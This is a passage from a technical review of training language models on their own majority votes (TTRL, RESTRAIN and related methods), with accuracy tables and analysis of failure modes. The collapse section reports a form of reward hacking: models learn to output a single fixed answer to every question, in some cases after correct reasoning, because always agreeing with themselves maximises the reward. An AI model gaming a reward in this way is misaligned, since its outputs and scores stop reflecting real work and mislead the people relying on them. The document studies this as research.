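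Answer options also prevent different wordings from splitting the vote, since "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" would share one letter. But they limit the number of possible wrong answers, so wrong answers coincide more often than on most open mathematics questions, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* shows.

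## Training a model on its own majority vote

RLVR can change which answer a model gives most often, but it needs questions with checkable answers. To train on questions without known answers, several groups have used the model's majority vote instead. They sample answers to a question, treat the most common one as correct, reward the samples that agree with it, update the model and repeat.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

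Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained models in this way on the questions of a benchmark, without the answers, and then tested them on the same questions. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). For each question, it works as follows:

1. Sample 64 responses and extract their final answers.
2. Take the most common answer as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the responses. Give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
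4. Update the model with GRPO, which makes the rewarded responses more probable.
5. Return to the question later and take a new vote with the updated model. Training makes 10 passes through MATH-500 and 80 through the 30 questions of AIME 2024.

The table shows the accuracy of single samples before and after training:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
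| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

Training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on the others. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on its own majority vote came close to the accuracy it reached through reinforcement learning on the same questions with the true answers.

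Some of these gains look larger than they are because the starting scores are low. Zuo and colleagues report a starting score of 32.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, while Kim and colleagues measured 60.6% for single samples from the same model and 72.0% for a vote. Zuo and colleagues limited most models to 3,072 tokens per response. On the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, the untrained model wrote 2,339 tokens on average and scored only 25.9%, which is lower than its score on medium problems. After training, it wrote 624 tokens and scored 71.2%. The untrained model probably often rambled without giving a usable answer. If so, much of the improvement came from learning to stop.

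### Why training should not beat the starting vote

On a single question, rewarding agreement with the majority vote can only make the most common answer more common. If training continues until every sample gives that answer, the model will be right only on the questions where its most common answer was right at the start. Its accuracy will then equal the limit that maj@n approaches for the untrained model as n grows, so training would reduce the number of samples needed without raising that limit.

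*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proves a version of this argument. In the simplified version of RLVR described earlier, training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by exp(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With votes as labels, each ideal update instead multiplies the odds of the most common answer by this factor, so its probability approaches 1 over repeated updates. A real update moves the model only part of the way to the ideal result.

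Take two questions. On question A, the correct answer has 40% of the probability and no wrong answer has more than 25%. Question B is the earlier example in which a correct answer with 30% loses to a wrong one with 45%. If every round doubles the odds of the modal answer, the probabilities change as follows:

| Rounds | A: correct | B: correct | B: common wrong answer | Average accuracy of one sample |
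|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| 1 | 57.1% | 20.7% | 62.1% | 38.9% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 7.2% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 2.0% | 96.3% | 48.8% |

Average accuracy rises towards 50%, which is what a majority vote over many samples would have scored before training. Meanwhile, the chance of sampling the correct answer to B at least once in ten tries falls from 97% to 18%, so a verifier that could have picked out that answer before training will now usually not find it among the ten samples.

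### How training can beat it anyway

The argument assumes that the majority answer to each question stays the same during training. Zuo and colleagues report results that contradict this. After training, single samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate on every benchmark than a 64-sample vote had been before training. On MATH-500, the accuracy of the vote itself rose from 66.4% to 85.2%.

The low starting scores weaken this evidence too, since Kim and colleagues got a majority-vote score above 66.4% from a model a fifth of the size. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on unlabelled test questions in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), and found only limited gains over a 32-sample majority vote from the model before this training.

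A better test uses questions that played no part in training. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its votes for other mathematics problems and then tested it on the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Before training, the model's vote was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, its vote was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would change, and only 4.4% of the correct votes had become wrong. Training on votes can therefore correct some wrong votes.

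The likely reason is that all questions share one set of parameters, so what the model learns from one affects its answers to others. Wilson and colleagues measured that, with 64 to 128 questions per update, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. They estimated that the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of 76 training questions where the majority vote was wrong.

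The two-question example shows how this can change a vote. Suppose A and B need the same method, and each round of training on A multiplies the weight of B's correct answer by 2.5, while B's own wrong label still doubles the weight of the wrong answer. After two rounds and rescaling, the correct answer has 47.8% and the wrong one 45.9%. The next vote on B is then likely to pick the correct answer, and training on that label makes the correct answer more probable. The factor of 2.5 is arbitrary, but the vote on B can't change without some effect of this kind.

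Wrong labels do little damage if they push the parameters in unrelated directions. If each true reward r, which is 0 or 1, flips at random with probability ε, its expected value becomes (1−2ε)·r + ε. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant ε. The expected update keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1−2ε, so flipping 20% of the rewards makes it 60% as large.

Wilson and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the direction of each update with that of an update from true answers, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Updates with 20% random flips scored about 1, while updates with the same share of flips chosen by one rule based on response length scored 0.29. Updates from majority votes scored 0.997, so the errors in the votes behaved like random ones. The method should fail where the same mistake affects many questions, as with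 a widespread misconception.

Although the two kinds of training moved the model in nearly the same direction at each step, they had different effects on vote accuracy. On all of MATH-500, 20 steps with vote labels raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while 20 steps with true answers raised it to 84.5%. The gains in single-sample accuracy were much closer, at 23.7 points with vote labels and 26.2 with true answers. Vote training therefore mostly brought single samples closer to the vote. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model for this comparison, and they cite evidence that Qwen models improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness.

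#### Do improving labels or lucky rewards explain the gain?

Zuo and colleagues point out that the labels improve as the model does, because each vote comes from the current model. Shafayat and colleagues instead took all the votes once, from the model before training, and found similar performance and more stable training. Wilson and colleagues found that old labels gave only 63% of the useful part of an update, compared with 98% for fresh ones, though both were about equally accurate. Both findings can hold if old labels mainly slow training down.

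Zuo and colleagues also argue that a wrong label still gives most answers the right reward. Suppose the true answer is 7 and the vote returns 5. A sample that answers 9 still correctly gets a reward of 0. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the first labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because the wrong answers varied so much that few matched the label.

The 92% reward accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because the untrained model was right only about 13% of the time. Giving every response a reward of 0 would have been about 87% accurate, and the model would have learned nothing. When a question's label is wrong, the only responses rewarded are wrong, and the correct ones get 0. If the errors are scattered, fewer wrong responses match the label and get a reward, but this can't make the correct answer win the vote on that question. That improvement has to come from training on other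 questions.

### Confident errors and collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, to rule out help from other questions. They rewarded responses in which the model was confident, which has a similar effect to rewarding agreement. On 22 problems, the model's greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more certain of it. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

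Long runs on many questions fail more severely. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. At first, accuracy on other tests rose as fast as it did when training with true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance reached with true answers, and then collapsed while the reward kept rising. By the end, the model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

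That behaviour maximises the reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses from a Qwen2.5-3B model after 846 training steps on science questions. In one, the model correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in the other it derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Yet both responses give 0 as the final answer and receive the full reward.

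He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with five label-free rewards, including several that use the model's confidence in place of votes. Changing the temperature, the batch size, the number of samples or the penalty for moving away from the original model mostly affected when the collapse came. With the most stable settings, training lasted about 1,000 steps before the collapse. The model's token probabilities also became concentrated faster than in training on true answers. But coverage may not fall at first. After 10 steps, Wilson and colleagues' models had about the same pass@64 on the hardest MATH-500 problems whether they were trained on votes (86.2%) or true answers (85.5%).

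Whether training collapses depends heavily on the number of training questions. In He and colleagues' experiments, runs of 600 steps were stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Training on a few problems also changed the model less. Shafayat and colleagues add that once the model's samples agree on every question in a small set, all rewards are equal and learning stops, whereas a large set still has questions on which the model can increase its reward by giving a stock answer. This helps explain why TTRL was stable on small benchmarks.

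The number of steps before collapse also depends on the starting model, and ranged from 34 to 383 across seven models. The model that collapsed first gained 0.4 points on AIME 2024 from training with true answers, and the one that collapsed last gained 17.

He and colleagues call the underlying limit a confidence-correctness ceiling, meaning that a reward based on the model's own preferences helps only to the extent that those preferences track the truth. Taking more samples per vote doesn't raise this ceiling, because it can't correct the model's most likely answer when that answer is wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that there is generally no way even to detect such an error without outside information.

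### Attempts to prevent the collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. In Shafayat and colleagues' runs, accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so correct answers for 1% of the training problems were enough to locate the peak. Training only on the third of the problems where the model's answers agreed most also delayed the collapse, and this method requires no correct answers.

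Other methods make it harder for the model to earn reward by agreeing with itself. *Co-rewarding* (2025) uses votes on both the original and a rephrased version of each question. With this method, voting accuracy stayed stable for three Qwen models, whereas it fell sharply with ordinary majority-vote training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an external tool to check the answers, so a popular wrong answer can lose its reward. In an experiment by He and colleagues, models checked their own work on a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number. Checking an expression is much easier than finding one, and accuracy kept improving without collapsing.

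Yu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *RESTRAIN*, keep the model's own answers as the only source of labels but trust the vote less. Their method changes the training in three ways:

- Every distinct answer serves as a possible label, with a weight that grows with its share of the votes. A correct minority answer can then earn some reward.
- If the leading answer has too few votes, every response to the question gets a reward of 0 and an extra penalty. The model has to move away from all of them.
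- Questions on which the original model showed little agreement have less influence throughout training.

They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 problems from DAPO. The first column of results averages their four mathematics benchmarks, and MMLU STEM is the science and mathematics part of MMLU:

| Training | Mathematics | MMLU STEM | GPQA Diamond | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 58.3% | 32.2% | 38.0% |
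| TTRL | 40.0% | 59.4% | 33.6% | 42.2% |
| Votes taken once, before training | 40.7% | 59.4% | 34.5% | 43.1% |
| RESTRAIN | 46.1% | 80.9% | 40.2% | 51.0% |
| True answers | 49.0% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 51.4% |

Yu and colleagues stress that RESTRAIN comes within 0.4 points of training with true answers. The gap in mathematics is 2.9 points, but RESTRAIN's high score on MMLU STEM offsets most of that gap. That score may partly reflect answer format. Their other base model started at 8.6% on MMLU STEM, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the scoring program must have failed to read many of its answers.

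RESTRAIN clearly improves on TTRL, but it doesn't remove the ceiling. Its explicit penalty applies where agreement is low, although Yu and colleagues describe the method as penalising overconfidence. If 90% of the samples give the same wrong answer, that answer still gets the largest weight.

### Training a model for a later vote

A developer who has true answers and plans to use voting can train for the vote directly. Ordinary training keeps raising the probability of a correct answer that already wins easily. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, weight each question by how much a small increase in p, the probability of the correct answer, would raise the chance of winning. If an answer needs k of N votes to win, the weight in reinforcement learning is

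```
w = N · C(N−1, k−1) · p^(k−1) · (1−p)^(N−k)
```

With 16 votes and 6 needed to win, w is about 3.4 when p is 35%, but only 0.009 when p is 5% and practically zero when p is 90%. Training therefore concentrates on questions where the vote is close. The drawback is that questions the model very rarely answers correctly contribute almost nothing to training.

The method improved the accuracy of Mistral-7B's majority votes on MATH by a few points. The best version with fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the accuracy of a 16-sample vote from 23.6% to 25.9%. Reinforcement learning raised it from 19.2% to 23.0% but barely changed the accuracy of single samples. The standard errors are about two points, so these gains are suggestive at best.

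### Labels that predict one another

A vote looks at one question at a time. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead look for labels that make sense together across many questions. Their tasks are classifications, such as deciding whether a claim is true or which of two replies is more helpful. For a set of examples x_i with labels y_i, they compute

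```
score = α · Σ_i log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) − contradictions
```

The first part, mutual predictability, is high when the model can infer each label from the others. The second part counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same problem both being labelled correct. α sets the balance between the two.

Suppose one claim is that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another is that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests. A model that has learned the concept of harmlessness can predict either claim's label from the other's if both are labeled "true", but not if one is labeled "true" and the other "false".

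The possible labellings are far too numerous to try them all, so the method searches step by step. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves and sometimes even if it doesn't, which helps it escape bad early choices. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the labels it found.

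The table shows the results for Llama 3 models. The last column uses labels from a vote over ten GPT-4o samples per example:

| Task | Reference labels | Mutually predictable labels | GPT-4o votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Which post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |
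| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |

The reference labels are the correct answers, except for Alpaca, where they are individual human annotators' labels. On the question about blog authors, people scored only 60%. The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't isolate the effect of voting, because a different model did the labelling. But the nine-point gap on misconceptions is what one would expect if repeated samples reflect the same false belief and other questions can help correct it.

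Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet, which they then used to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

The search can collapse much as vote training does. Giving every example the same label makes each label easy to predict, and on Alpaca the search almost always ended with identical labels when the researchers removed the check for contradictions.

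The method also finds only concepts that are already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues built a test in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem doesn't include mentioning the sun. Coherence can't show which of several coherent concepts the user has in mind, and a consistent set of false beliefs could in principle score well too. Human labels also worked better for some hard judgements. On two difficult parts of a benchmark for reward models, most of the models they tested were close to chance, while the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.
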